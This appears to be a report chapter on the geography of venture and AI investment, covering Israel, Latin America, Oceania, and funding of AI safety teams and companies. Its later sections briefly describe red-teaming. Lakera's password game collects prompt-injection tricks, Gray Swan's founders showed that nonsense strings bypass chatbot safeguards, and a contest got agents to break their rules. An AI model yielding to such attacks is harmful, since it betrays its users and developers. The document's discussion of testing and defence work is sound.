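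Foreign investment, by contrast, fell when investors could not visit. *The Staying Power of Face-to-face in the Global Venture Capital Market* (Bellucci, Borisov and colleagues, 2024) compares deals involving foreign investors with purely domestic ones in 90 countries from 2019 to 2021, before and after each country banned all incoming travel. Domestic investors could still travel inside the country as far as local rules allowed. Depending on the method, the bans reduced the amount invested in foreign deals by up to 39 percent and the number of those deals by up to 6 percent. The drop was larger for early-stage deals and younger companies. Differences in language and culture did not significantly change the effect.

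Investors seem able to do without meetings when they can get reliable information another way. A fund in Paris can ask someone it trusts about a start-up in Lyon, but it may have nobody to ask about one in Montevideo. If that start-up is still at the seed stage, there are no sales figures to check either.

Remote work also didn't break up the American hubs. Alekseeva, Dalla Fontana and colleagues found that American investors became 15 percent less likely to invest in their own state after the pandemic began, or 5 percent less likely when each firm was compared with its own earlier behaviour. Some investments moved from the hubs to other areas, but they saw "no striking change in the geography".

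Even that shift partly reversed. The Bay Area's share of American deals fell below 20 percent in 2021 and 2022, the only two years of the past decade when it did, according to Stanford. By 2025 it was back to 22 percent. Venture firms in Miami and Austin raised record amounts during 2021 and 2022, but in 2025 Miami had its weakest year since 2018, and Austin's firms raised $0.2 million, apart from a fund of nearly $1 billion at 8VC. Firms in 70 American markets finished raising a fund in 2022, compared with firms in only 35 in 2025.

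This can be true even if Han and colleagues are right, because average distance can rise while money becomes more concentrated. For example, a New York fund that switches from backing companies in Brooklyn to backing companies in San Francisco is investing thousands of kilometres farther away, but in a bigger hub. Han and colleagues considered this possibility for 2020 and 2021 and found that poorer regions did receive more deals. The AI boom came afterwards, and in the United States it seems to have pulled money back toward the hubs. Online meetings have probably made investors more willing to back distant companies, without making most investors look for them.

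### How Israel became a hub

Israel had good engineers long before it had a venture industry. Intel opened a chip design centre in Haifa in 1974, and the army's intelligence units were training young people in electronics and code-breaking even earlier. Venture capital was scarce until the 1990s, so neither fully explains why Israel became a hub.

The government's first attempt to fix this, a programme called Inbal, began in 1992. It guaranteed up to 70 percent of the value of venture funds listed on the Tel Aviv stock exchange. The funds performed poorly, and the programme soon faded.

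Yozma, Hebrew for "initiative", followed in 1993 with $100 million of public money. It put about $80 million into ten private venture funds, up to $8 million in each, and invested the rest directly in companies. Private partners had to supply at least 60 percent of each fund and include an established foreign investor and an Israeli financial institution. For about five years, the partners could buy the government's share at its original cost plus interest.

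If the government put $8 million into a $20 million fund and the fund's investments tripled in value to $60 million, the government's 40 percent share would be worth $24 million. If the partners could buy that share for $10 million, including interest, they would gain $14 million. If the investments lost half their value, the partners would not exercise the option and would bear their own share of the loss. Unlike Inbal, which had reduced investors' losses, Yozma increased their gains when investments succeeded. Partners in eight of the ten funds bought the government out.

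Requiring a foreign partner may have mattered even more than the option. Sorenson and Stuart found that investors will fund distant companies when they trust someone close to those companies, and Yozma gave foreign investors such contacts. An American firm that had shared a fund with Israeli managers for five years could ask them about other start-ups in Tel Aviv.

Nobody can test Yozma's effect the way Bernstein and colleagues tested the effect of visits, because Israel is a single case and other things changed at the same time. Hundreds of thousands of immigrants arrived from the former Soviet Union, many of them engineers and scientists. American investors were eager for technology shares, so Israeli companies could list on the Nasdaq exchange. Inbal failed with the same engineers and almost the same timing, which shows that a subsidy alone was not enough. But New Zealand copied Yozma's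 buy-out option in the early 2000s and did not become a comparable hub. Yozma probably sped up the growth of a venture industry for which Israel already had the people, so it would be a mistake to expect the same result in a country without them.

The military's contribution is clearest in cybersecurity. Israel conscripts most of its young Jewish citizens at 18, and intelligence units such as Unit 8200 choose recruits with unusual technical ability. They spend years attacking and defending real networks, with colleagues who may later become co-founders. Gil Shwed served in Unit 8200 before helping to found Check Point, one of the first big firewall companies, in 1993. It is hard to know how much the training adds, because a unit that picks the country's most talented teenagers would produce successful founders even if it taught them very little.

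Foreign research centres in Israel gave engineers experience building products for a world market, and some then left to start companies. The centres also compete with start-ups for engineers, often at higher salaries, so their net effect could be positive or negative. The strongest argument in their favour is that American technology companies with staff in Israel understand the Israeli companies they buy.

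Those purchases matter because Israel has only about ten million people. Its start-ups have to sell abroad almost from the beginning, and investors who want their money back have to find foreign buyers. The cybersecurity company Wiz illustrates most of the reasons Israel is a hub. Its founders, who had served in military intelligence, sold an earlier company, Adallom, to Microsoft in 2015 and went to work for Microsoft in Israel. They left to start Wiz in 2020 and sold it to Google for $32 billion. Military training, a foreign research centre, money from abroad and two American buyers all played a part, and it would be hard to say which was essential.

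### What the complexity ranking measures

*The Geoeconomics of Venture Capital* (Leroy, Marim and colleagues, 2026) ranks countries by their mix of venture-backed technologies and places Israel second, almost tied with the United States. The study sorted start-ups in the countries with the most venture funding into 18 fields, such as AI, cybersecurity, medical technology and energy storage, using Crunchbase data and a language model that read each company's description.

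They count a country as specialised in a field if its share of the sample countries' venture money in that field is at least as large as its share of their venture money overall. Israel's start-ups had raised about 1.4 percent of the total by 2024, so Israel would count as specialised in cybersecurity if it had at least 1.4 percent of the cybersecurity money. The United States, with 53 percent of the total, would need at least 53 percent.

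The index then rewards countries for specialising in fields that few others specialise in, particularly if those others also score highly. In symbols, M is a table with a 1 wherever a country is specialised in a field and a 0 elsewhere. Country scores x and field scores y have to satisfy two equations at once:

x = αMy and y = βMᵀx

where α and β only set the scale. A country's score is proportional to the sum of its fields' scores, and a field's score to the sum of its countries' scores. Several sets of scores solve these equations. The one with the largest eigenvalue mostly reflects how many specialisations each country has, so the authors discard it and use the next, which captures differences in the type of specialisation.

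Only two countries specialise in cloud computing and only two in biotechnology, but cloud computing scores 1.000 and biotechnology 0.566, because the two cloud specialists are the United States and Israel, which top the country ranking. This is somewhat circular, since Israel scores highly partly because it specialises in cloud computing, which scores highly because Israel specialises in it. Indices of this kind work this way, so the score measures a country's position relative to others.

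| Country | Raised by start-ups in the sample, to 2024 | Specialised fields, 2024 | Index score, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $2,294bn | 10 | 0.685 |
| Israel | $62bn | 10 | 0.680 |
| China | $573bn | 8 | 0.539 |
| France | $90bn | 6 | 0.505 |
| United Kingdom | $269bn | 5 | 0.233 |
| Sweden | $55bn | 3 | 0.149 |

Israel's score is nearly the same as that of the United States, although American start-ups had raised 37 times as much. British start-ups had raised more than four times as much as Israeli ones, but Britain ranks twelfth out of sixteen. The index is therefore a very poor guide to how much money a founder can raise.

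It also reveals little about AI in particular. Seven countries specialise in AI, which places AI sixth among the 18 fields. Israel owes its position more to cloud computing, cybersecurity and medical technology than to AI. Only Israel, the United States and China specialise in cybersecurity, which fits the military training explanation, although the paper makes no claims about causes.

The method may rank small countries too high because it rounds each country's yearly investment in a field up to the next $100 million, so a single $5 million deal can look like a specialisation in a small field. A version that combines two years of investment also ranks the United States and Israel first and second, and Israel has held second place in both versions since 2021. The ranking is good evidence that Israeli venture capital goes into an unusual mix of technologies, much like the American mix, and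 that this is not the result of one lucky year.

### What Israel lacks

Israel has no company that raises money on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic. At their 2025 rate of fundraising, all Israeli AI companies together would need about 35 years to raise as much as Anthropic had by mid-2026, and about 50 years to match OpenAI. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer of language models founded in 2017, had raised about $336 million by the end of 2023. That is a lot for a software company, but frontier companies now raise hundreds of times as much.

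Local venture funds could not close the gap even if they put all their money into one company. Foreign investors could, but they would have to prefer a new developer in Tel Aviv to an established one in San Francisco. Safe Superintelligence has raised billions and has offices in both Tel Aviv and the Bay Area, but The AI Economy counts it as a Bay Area company.

Israel also loses companies as they grow, at least on paper. Wiz had its headquarters in New York and much of its engineering in Tel Aviv. When Google completed its purchase of Wiz in early 2026, PitchBook-NVCA (2026) included the deal in the American figures, where Wiz and xAI made up 81.2 percent of the quarter's exit value. Leroy and colleagues warn that their own data have the same weakness because they also go by headquarters. Check Point has kept its headquarters in Israel for more than thirty years, but many founders move to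 the United States, where the biggest customers and investors are.

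## What do Latin America and Oceania receive?

Companies in Latin America and Oceania probably received at most about 2 percent of the world's AI investment in 2025. Most deals in both regions are small and early-stage, as they are everywhere. By amount invested, however, Latin America went from mostly early-stage to mostly late-stage within a single quarter. Australia is in a stronger position than any Latin American country.

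### Latin America's share of AI investment

The *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2025), published by ECLAC, a United Nations economic commission, and Chile's national AI centre, estimates that the 19 countries it covers attract 1.12 percent of the world's AI investment. These countries have 8.8 percent of the world's people and 6.6 percent of its economic output, so their share of AI investment is about a sixth of their share of output. The foreword cites another ECLAC study that puts this ratio at a quarter.

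Latin America's share of AI investment probably fell in 2025. Private AI investment worldwide grew by 127.5 percent that year, according to Stanford HAI, while Latin American venture capital across all industries hardly changed. Crunchbase counted $4.1 billion, in figures that CryptoRank republished. Even if all of it had gone to AI companies, it would have been only 1.6 percent of the OECD's world total for AI, or 1.2 percent of Stanford HAI's.

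No Latin American country is among Stanford HAI's top fifteen for AI investment or for newly funded AI companies. Sweden ranked fifteenth for investment with $970 million, and Spain ranked fifteenth for companies with 33, so no Latin American country exceeded either figure. Brazil has about 213 million people, so its AI companies raised less than $5 per resident, compared with $9 in China and $90 in Australia.

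For trends over time, total venture capital is a better-documented measure than AI investment. Four organisations count it:

| Venture capital in Latin America, all industries | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAVCA | $16.0bn | $8.0bn | $4.3bn |
| CB Insights | $20.1bn | – | $4.8bn |
| Crunchbase | – | $8.4bn | $4.1bn |
| Latinometrics | About $17bn | $9.5bn | $3.8bn |

Grupo de Diarios América's *Capital de riesgo en startups cae a US$ 4.300 millones* gives the recent totals from LAVCA, Latin America's association of private investors, and Latinometrics, which publishes data about the region. The CB Insights figures come from Crowdfund Insider's *Latin America's Venture Capital Ecosystem Examined in New Report* (2026). LAVCA's 2025 total includes $600 million of venture debt, which start-ups have to repay, so they sold only about $3.7 billion of shares.

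All four show that the market is small and far below its peak. By LAVCA's count, Latin American start-ups raised about $50 billion between 2017 and 2025, less than the $65 billion Anthropic raised in a single round in 2026.

Venture funding in Latin America shows signs of growth in 2026. Brazilian start-ups raised $609 million in the third quarter, up 56 percent (Azevedo, 2026, *Venture capital em startups brasileiras cresce 56% na contramão do mundo*). Azevedo credits financial technology and investors' new interest in business software with AI built in. In November, Kaszek, the region's largest venture firm, raised $650 million for early-stage AI start-ups (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kaszek closes $650M fund to back AI startups across Latin America*). Kaszek calls it the region's biggest early-stage fund to date. If the firm invests the money over four years, it will add roughly $160 million a year.

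LAVCA (2026) finds that Latin America's venture-backed AI companies focus on applications for businesses. These companies may buy security tools or testing for their own products, but a company that only builds on someone else's model has little reason to employ alignment researchers.

### Is Latin America an early-stage market?

In the first half of 2025, early-stage rounds accounted for 54 percent of the money, according to LAVCA's *Ecosystem Insights*. For the whole year the share was 52 percent, or $2.2 billion. The OECD puts the share for AI deals worldwide at about a quarter.

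Unlike the OECD, LAVCA counts Series B as early-stage and lists seed rounds separately. Of the $3.7 billion that Latin American start-ups raised by selling shares in 2025, about $0.5 billion came in seed rounds, $2.2 billion in Series A and B, and $1.0 billion in later rounds.

If Series B made up half of the $2.2 billion, the early-stage share by the OECD's definition would be 43 percent. To bring that share down to a quarter, Series B would have to make up about four fifths of the money, which is unlikely because far fewer companies reach Series B than Series A. So Latin America did lean towards early-stage investment in 2025, although these figures cover all industries and the OECD's cover only AI.

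The main reason is that late-stage investors left. Late-stage investment fell 89 percent, from $9.5 billion in 2021 to $1.0 billion in 2025. Early-stage investment fell less, from about $5 billion to $2.2 billion. Half of all early-stage investments between 2023 and 2025 were follow-on deals in companies that already had backers. The number of start-ups raising venture capital for the first time fell from 651 in 2022 to 352 in 2024.

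Late-stage money then came back in the first quarter of 2026. Of the $1.03 billion Crunchbase counted that quarter, $761 million went to late-stage and growth deals, $179 million to early-stage rounds and $92 million to angel and seed rounds, according to Foley & Lardner (2026). Crunchbase and LAVCA draw the line between early and late stage in the same place, so a difference in definitions can't explain the change.

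Kavak, a Mexican company that sells used cars online, raised $300 million of that money in one round. The table compares the quarter with earlier ones, using growth rates from Foley & Lardner to calculate the older late-stage figures.

| Latin America, all industries | Total | Late-stage and growth | Late-stage share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $920m | $295m | 32% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $1,085m | $251m | 23% |
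| First quarter of 2026 | $1,032m | $761m | 74% |
| First quarter of 2026 without Kavak | $732m | $461m | 63% |

Kavak's round was larger than all the late-stage deals of the previous quarter combined. It accounts for almost 60 percent of the rise in late-stage money, but the late-stage share would have been high even without it. A few other large deals must have closed at about the same time, while seed and early-stage funding fell.

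The Kavak deal reversed the order of the two biggest markets. Mexican start-ups raised $404 million and Brazilian ones $240 million, making this only the second quarter since 2012 in which Mexico was ahead in Crunchbase's data. Without the deal, Mexican start-ups would have raised $104 million, less than half of Brazil's total.

This happens easily in a market that takes in about $1 billion a quarter. The average late-stage AI deal worldwide was worth $131 million in 2025, according to the OECD. One deal of that size would be about an eighth of a normal Latin American quarter, but only about a thousandth of the $114.9 billion that US start-ups raised in the last quarter of 2025.

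Missing or disputed deals have the same effect. Crunchbase's figures put Mexico 48 percent behind Brazil in 2025, while LAVCA's put it only 14 percent behind. According to El Cronista's *La inversión en venture capital en Latam vive su mejor primer trimestre*, LAVCA counts $1.3 billion for the first quarter of 2026, one-fourth more than Crunchbase. The article also suggests that the two disagree about which country led that quarter, but they may not, because the percentages it quotes from LAVCA are the ones LAVCA gives for all of 2025.

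Annual funding totals are more reliable than quarterly ones, but even they depend on a few companies. Five companies, none of them mainly an AI company, raised about 25% of Latin America's venture money in 2025: the lenders Plata, Klar and Addi, the business software company Omie, and Kavak.

### What a typical founder can raise

Most founders raise far less than $300 million. Startupi's *Num ano de nove dígitos, América Latina agora rima com mega-rodadas* (2026) cites data from the consulting firm Cuantico VP showing that Latin America's median seed round in 2026 is $2 million and its median Series A is $10 million. The American software medians used for Ashgrove's fictional rounds were $4.5 million and $14.4 million. The median Latin American seed round is thus less than half as large, but salaries are usually lower there too.

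The typical deal in Latin America has grown since the boom. CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026) reports that the median rose from $1.1 million in 2021 to $1.9 million in 2025, while the US median barely moved, from $3.9 million to $4.0 million. Total investment in Latin America fell by three quarters over the same period, and investors now fund far fewer companies.

A few AI companies raise much more. Humand, an Argentine company whose AI platform serves workers without desks, raised $66 million in what Startupi calls the largest Series A in Latin American history. Decade, a Brazilian company founded by former Nubank executives, raised $85 million at the seed stage, before releasing a product to the public. José Kont, a partner at Cuantico VP, warns that founders who cite such rounds may copy the valuation without having the customers to justify it.

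The hardest step for start-ups is raising a Series A after the seed round. LAVCA followed 2,002 start-ups that raised seed money between 2019 and mid-2024. Of those that raised it in 2019, 16 percent reached Series A within two years, compared with 3 percent of those that raised it in 2022. The method leaves out rounds without a series label, so some of the others may have raised money informally or through a second seed round. The 2022 group also needed more money just after the boom ended. Still, a safety start-up with slow sales would be taking a big risk if it planned its finances around a Series A.

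Carolina Oliveira, who leads KPMG's work with private companies in Brazil and South America, describes "an acceleration on seed investment" in KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1’26* (2026), which she credits to fast-growing AI start-ups. But Crunchbase data show that seed funding in the region fell that quarter, both in money and in number of rounds. Oliveira may still be right about Brazil or about AI.

Brazil and Mexico took 78.5 percent of Latin America's venture money in 2025, but some smaller places are gaining ground. Montevideo rose from 28th among Latin American cities by number of venture deals in 2019 to 7th in 2024, though São Paulo is still first by a long way. A founder in Montevideo is more likely to meet a local investor now than a few years ago.

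### Foreign investors and relocation

Large rounds in Latin America depend heavily on foreign investors. In Mexico, international investors supplied about 92 percent of the money in 2025, according to the Latinometrics analysis. According to the same analysis, the experienced regional firms Kaszek, Monashees, Canary, Nazca and Atlántico have far less to invest than Andreessen Horowitz or SoftBank. Decade's seed investors included two American firms, Greenoaks and Benchmark.

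Local investors matter more at the early stages. LAVCA credits them with supporting seed and early-stage deals in 2025. Its list of the most active late-stage investors is much more international, with General Atlantic, Warburg Pincus and SoftBank alongside the regional firms Kaszek and Monashees. This fits the collapse in funding after 2021, when late-stage investment fell much faster than early-stage investment. A safety company in Bogotá could probably seek its first million dollars from local investors, but it would have to convince an investor in New York or San Francisco to fund an expansion.

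Many Latin American founders register a parent company in Delaware or the Cayman Islands because foreign investors often prefer to own shares in a company governed by laws they know. Registering abroad doesn't by itself remove a deal from the regional totals, but moving the head office abroad does. The totals therefore leave out some companies that Latin Americans founded and still partly staff in the region, and nobody knows exactly how many.

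### Australia, New Zealand and the Pacific

Australia ranked ninth in the world for private AI investment in 2025, with $2.52 billion, just behind Israel and ahead of Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea and Japan. It had 38 newly funded AI companies, the same number as Italy. In 2024 it had 23, according to an earlier edition of the AI Index that MUFG reproduces. This 65 percent increase is close to the world average of 71 percent, so Australia's share of newly funded AI companies changed little.

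The investment total is less steady. Australian AI companies raised $6.5 billion between 2013 and 2025, 39 percent of it in 2025. Australia ranks thirteenth over the whole period, and one or two very large deals could account for the jump to ninth.

Figures for all industries also suggest this. CB Insights counted $0.8 billion of venture funding in Oceania in the last quarter of 2025. At that pace the region would raise $3.2 billion in a year, and Australian AI companies would account for nearly 80 percent. That share is possible, but it seems more likely that Stanford HAI's total includes some financing that CB Insights doesn't count as venture capital, or that the region raised more in earlier quarters.

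| All industries, fourth quarter of 2025 | United States | Latin America | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture funding | $114.9bn | $1.3bn | $0.8bn |
| Deals | 2,564 | 149 | 104 |
| Share of world funding | 76% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Share of world funding without deals of $100m or more | 51% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Share of world deals | 39% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Median deal, full year | $4.0m | $1.9m | $2.2m |

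Deals of $100 million or more account for much of the funding gap. Excluding them roughly doubles each region's share of world funding, but the shares remain very small. Oceania had one such deal in the quarter, worth $0.3 billion, more than a third of the region's total. Its other 103 deals averaged about $5 million.

The evidence on deal stage in Oceania is indirect. The median deal there is $2.2 million, close to the worldwide median of $2.4 million for early-stage deals and far below the $23.2 million median for mid-stage deals. Most deals in Oceania must therefore be early-stage, but they may not account for most of the money, since a single large round can exceed dozens of seed rounds combined, as it did in Mexico.

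Australia's pension funds are a source of large investments that most of Latin America lacks. Employers have to pay into these funds, which have grown very large. One of them, Aware Super, helped lead a $112 million round in 2025 for Harrison.ai, a Sydney company whose software reads medical scans. Foreign investors also back Australian companies. The American firm Bessemer led a $24 million round the same year for Relevance AI, which builds AI agents for businesses. Two deals are too few to show how much Australian companies rely on foreign money in general.

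Successful Australian companies still move abroad. Atlassian, a software company founded by two Sydney graduates in 2002, moved its legal parent to the United States in 2022. Airwallex, a payments company from Melbourne, now has headquarters in both Singapore and San Francisco. An Australian safety company that grew quickly would also have reason to move, since its main customers would be in California.

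New Zealand isn't in either of Stanford HAI's top fifteens, but that is weak evidence of low investment because the country has only 5.3 million people. If its AI companies had raised as much per resident as Australia's, they would have received about $480 million, half the total that put Sweden fifteenth. New Zealand also loses companies to larger markets. Rocket Lab, which began in Auckland, had its headquarters in California by the time it raised its biggest venture rounds. The Pacific island states have small populations and few investors, and there is no sign that they have received significant AI venture capital. Figures for Oceania therefore mostly describe Australia.

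### Safety work in the two regions

Australia has the more established safety organisations. The national science agency's Data61 unit, the University of Sydney and the insurer IAG set up Gradient Institute, a Sydney non-profit, in 2018. The institute advises companies and government agencies on using AI responsibly, and has studied what can go wrong when several AI agents interact. Clients pay for such advice, so the institute can earn part of its income without shareholders.

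Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training, uses mathematics that one of its founders, Daniel Murfet, worked on at the University of Melbourne. It started in 2023 with donations through Manifund, an online grants platform, and its researchers live in several countries. AI Safety Australia and New Zealand, a smaller group, runs a part-time course in technical safety research for people who don't want to leave their jobs or their city. The Australian government has also set up an AI Safety Institute.

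In Latin America, AI safety training is more developed than employment in the field. Students and researchers around the University of Buenos Aires run the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, which offers courses, reading groups and help with first research projects. A group like this needs money for rooms, some computing time and perhaps a few salaries, but investors would have no reason to fund it because it has nothing to sell.

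A professional team would cost more, but still little by the standards of venture capital. If ten researchers in Buenos Aires cost an average of $80,000 each, including equipment and office space, the team would need $800,000 a year. The region's median seed round of $2 million would pay for two and a half years, after which investors would expect enough sales to justify a Series A. Coefficient Giving's call for new safety organisations offers up to $2 million before the seed stage, so the largest grant would fund the same team for just as long without requiring sales.

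The region has people who could do such work. The full Spanish edition of the index, *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* (2025), lists about 23,000 active AI researchers in the 19 countries, but only 133 authors from the region had papers in the main programmes of 21 leading AI conferences in 2024. Brazil had 69 of them, Chile 38 and Argentina eight. Mexico, the region's second-largest venture market, had only five, as did Colombia.

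A donor looking for experienced researchers would therefore do better in Santiago than in Mexico City, although Mexican companies raise far more venture capital. The index's directors also call for rigorous tests of whether AI systems reason consistently, stay secure and follow human objectives, which is the kind of work that safety researchers do.

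## Which safety work do investors pay for, and where?

Investors pay for frontier safety work by funding frontier AI companies, which employ their own safety teams, and by buying shares in companies that sell safety products. Nearly all the money invested in safety-product companies goes to AI security and interpretability. Most of it goes to American companies, with Israeli companies a clear second.

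### Safety teams inside the frontier companies

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together had an estimated 373 people working full-time on safety in early 2026 (Olson 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*), out of more than 11,000 staff. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, about 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined.

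Mentat objects that nobody has defined what the count measures, which matters a great deal. A 2025 estimate of the whole field, based partly on research agendas and published work, includes only 15 full-time technical safety researchers at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's team can hardly have grown thirteenfold in a year, so the larger count presumably includes people who build misuse filters or test models before release, while the smaller one presumably covers mostly people who publish research.

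If each of the 373 people costs between $500,000 and $1 million a year, including shares, together they cost roughly $190 million to $370 million a year. Even the higher figure is less than 0.2 percent of the $217 billion that just two of the four companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, raised in the first half of 2026.

Computing time could cost more than salaries, and it is even harder to see from outside. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said on leaving that the researchers had at times struggled to get compute. Better data may come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes tracking how frontier AI companies allocate compute and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own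 allocation. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its planned stock market listing, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of the directors. An entity controlled by the seven founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. New shareholders therefore couldn't vote to shrink or enlarge the safety team.

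Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, argues that Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay real costs for safety, because it wants to sound like a normal company. That is a judgement about tone, and a prospectus is a poor place to look for candour about either. The financial figures are more useful here. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion of it on hand, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. (PitchBook-NVCA's lower total, $124.3 billion, covers venture capital up to the end of June.)

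Customers, more than investors, now cover the salaries of Anthropic's safety researchers. Investors funded the company when it had few customers, and they are now paying for its future chips, on which it has committed to spend roughly $800 billion. A fall in venture funding would probably hurt a small safety company before it hurt Anthropic's safety team.

### Where the in-house teams work

Investment is usually counted in the city where a company has its headquarters, so everything Anthropic has raised counts toward San Francisco, where its head office address is a private mailbox on Market Street. Most of its research staff do work in the city, but it also has offices in London, Zurich, Tokyo, Bengaluru and elsewhere. Many of these mainly sell and support its products. The most important exception for safety is London, where Anthropic recruits alignment researchers.

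Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and its safety researchers work there and in the Bay Area. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and funds it from its own revenue, so venture capital totals exclude one of the largest safety teams outside the United States. The team is in London because investors backed DeepMind as a start-up there in the early 2010s and the company stayed after the sale.

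A company can therefore choose to put in-house safety jobs in a city that attracts little AI investment. But frontier companies tend to open research offices where experienced AI researchers already live, and there is little sign of them building safety teams in Latin America or Oceania.

### Goodfire and the market for interpretability

Goodfire, a San Francisco company, raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, investors bought 12 percent of the company. Ashgrove, the fictional testing company, also sold 12 percent in its Series B, but for $24 million. Investors saw Goodfire as more than a typical software company at the same stage.

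Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes the company's product as a "model design environment". Customers use it to find which internal patterns produce a behaviour, change the behaviour, and monitor the model once it is in use. For example, Goodfire used interpretability to guide the training of a language model and halved how often it made things up.

The other half of Goodfire's business is science. A model that can predict something from biological data may have learned a pattern that no biologist knows about. Goodfire examined a model built by Prima Mente, a company that studies brain disease, and identified a new class of markers for detecting Alzheimer's. Goodfire also works with Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic, and the Arc Institute, which does biological research.

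B Capital led the round. The other investors included Lightspeed, Menlo Ventures, Salesforce Ventures, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Juniper Ventures, which specialises in safety companies. Anthropic had invested in the previous round, which raised $50 million in April 2025. Most of these are ordinary technology investors, who can easily value a fix for hallucinations or a new medical test.

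The company's early history is typical of a hub. Its founders left start-ups and non-profits and moved to San Francisco, and its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, had led a research team at Google DeepMind. They worked for months at South Park Commons, a community for founders in the city that also invests in start-ups and joined the company's 2026 round.

### Irregular and paid testing

Irregular tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and develops defences before the models come out. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it in Israel in 2023 as Pattern Labs. It raised $80 million in September 2025 from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, at a reported valuation of $450 million. Assaf Rappaport, who co-founded Wiz, also invested, so some of Israel's cybersecurity wealth has gone into testing frontier models. Much of the company's team is in Tel Aviv, but its main customers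 are in California and London.

Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among those customers. OpenAI cites Irregular's tests in the system cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. System cards are the documents developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic and the British government use SOLVE, Irregular's method for scoring how hard a hacking task is. Knowing that a model solved eight of ten tasks means little without such a score, because the tasks might all be easy.

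Sequoia Capital partly owns Irregular and is advertising it, but anyone can check the system cards. They show that a team with Israeli roots can sell tests to the most important frontier companies, which is encouraging for safety companies outside California. But Irregular's founders had unusual advantages. Nevo had worked at Google, Lahav had already published AI research, and Israel has many people who know how to attack a network.

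In 2025 Irregular had "millions in revenue", in Sequoia's words. Even $9 million would have been one fiftieth of its valuation. Irregular can sell to only a few frontier companies, and Sequoia expects the growth to come from ordinary businesses, most of which had barely begun to adopt AI. The investment therefore makes sense only if Irregular grows well beyond testing frontier models.

### Is Safe Superintelligence a safety company?

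Safe Superintelligence has raised about $3 billion, roughly ten times as much as Goodfire and Irregular together. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Its staff work in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. It raised $1 billion that September and $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. When it raised the $2 billion, it had no customers and only about 20 employees. Its investors include Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Greenoaks, Alphabet and Nvidia.

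In its founding statement, the company describes safety and capability as one technical problem and promises to keep safety ahead. The founders said they would sell nothing before building a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure could not distract them. Sutskever has since said the company might release systems before then. If we take the founders at their word, the company is by far the largest private investment in safety.

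But the company is better classed as a frontier AI company with an unusually strong stated commitment to safety. It is trying to build the systems that other safety researchers worry about, and its main product is not a way to test, understand or secure AI systems. It has published almost nothing about its methods, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $3 billion pays for safety research and how much for making models more capable.

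Its location is just as hard to classify. Assigning the $2 billion round to Tel Aviv instead of the Bay Area would add more than half to the $3.6 billion that Stanford HAI reports for all Israeli AI companies in 2025.

### Companies in Zurich and Pittsburgh

Lakera, which three engineers founded in Zurich in 2021, sells software that blocks messages meant to trick an AI assistant into ignoring its instructions or revealing confidential data. The company collects examples of these messages through Gandalf, an online game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. Each new trick that works helps Lakera improve its filter.

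Lakera raised $20 million in 2024. Atomico, a London venture firm, led the round, and the venture arms of Citi and Dropbox, which was also a Lakera customer, took part. In 2025 Check Point, the Israeli firewall company, agreed to buy Lakera and make it the base of a new AI security centre. Lakera's researchers kept their jobs in Zurich, at least at first, but decisions about what they work on moved to Check Point in Israel.

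Gray Swan is in Pittsburgh, far from the main venture centres. Its founders, Zico Kolter, Matt Fredrikson and Andy Zou, came from Carnegie Mellon University, where they had shown that a string of apparently meaningless characters could bypass many chatbots' safety training. The company sells automated attacks for testing models and filters for protecting them, and has raised $40 million in a single round. It also runs public contests that pay people to break AI systems.

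In a 2025 contest held with Britain's AI Security Institute, people tried to get 22 AI agents from several developers to break their rules. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000, or about one in thirty, succeeded. A frontier company can learn a lot from such a contest about how its agents fail, wherever the organiser is based.

Unlike most small cities, Pittsburgh has one of the world's best computer science departments. Kolter also sits on OpenAI's board and chairs its safety committee. Gray Swan is good evidence that a safety company can raise tens of millions of dollars outside the hubs, but weaker evidence that founders without such contacts could do the same.

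### How much money goes to safety companies

The table lists funding rounds of $30 million or more raised from January 2025 to June 2026 by companies that mainly test, explain or secure AI models. It leaves out Safe Superintelligence and companies that test AI products only for quality. The list is hand-picked and probably misses some rounds, especially in business security, where many companies sell similar products.

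| Company | Headquarters | Main product | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire (2026) | San Francisco | Interpretability | $150m |
| Noma Security (2025) | Tel Aviv and New York | Security for businesses' AI agents | $100m |
| Irregular (2025) | Tel Aviv | Testing and security for frontier models | $80m |
| WitnessAI (2026) | Mountain View, California | Monitoring of businesses' AI use | $58m |
| Goodfire (2025) | San Francisco | Interpretability | $50m |
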